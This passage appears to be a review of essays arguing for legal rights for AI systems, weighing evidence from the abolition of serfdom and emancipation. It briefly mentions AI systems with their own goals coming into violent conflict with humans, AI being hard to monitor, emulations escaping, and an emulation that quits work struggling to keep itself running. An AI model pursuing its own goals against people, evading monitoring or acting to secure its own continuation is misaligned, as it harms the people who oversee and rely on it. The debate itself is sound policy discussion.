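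Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* uses economic history to argue that AI systems should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. It cites a finding that the abolition of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by at least 39 percent and total output by nearly 18 percent. It also cites low productivity in East German energy and on Soviet collective farms, although central planning could explain much of that. The essay accepts that unfree labour often made owners rich while holding back everyone else. Owners would therefore have little reason to grant these rights voluntarily. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) starts instead from the danger that AI systems with their own goals could come into violent conflict with humans.

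The essay also claims that AI systems would be harder to punish and monitor than humans. That may be true of unfamiliar kinds of AI, but Hanson expects emulations to be easier to monitor and to keep from escaping.

A right to leave can help workers without raising replacement cost, as it did after emancipation for Jamaican families who had another way to support themselves. But an emulation that quit would still have to pay for the hardware it runs on. If wages had fallen close to running costs, it would have almost no savings and could not keep running for long without work.
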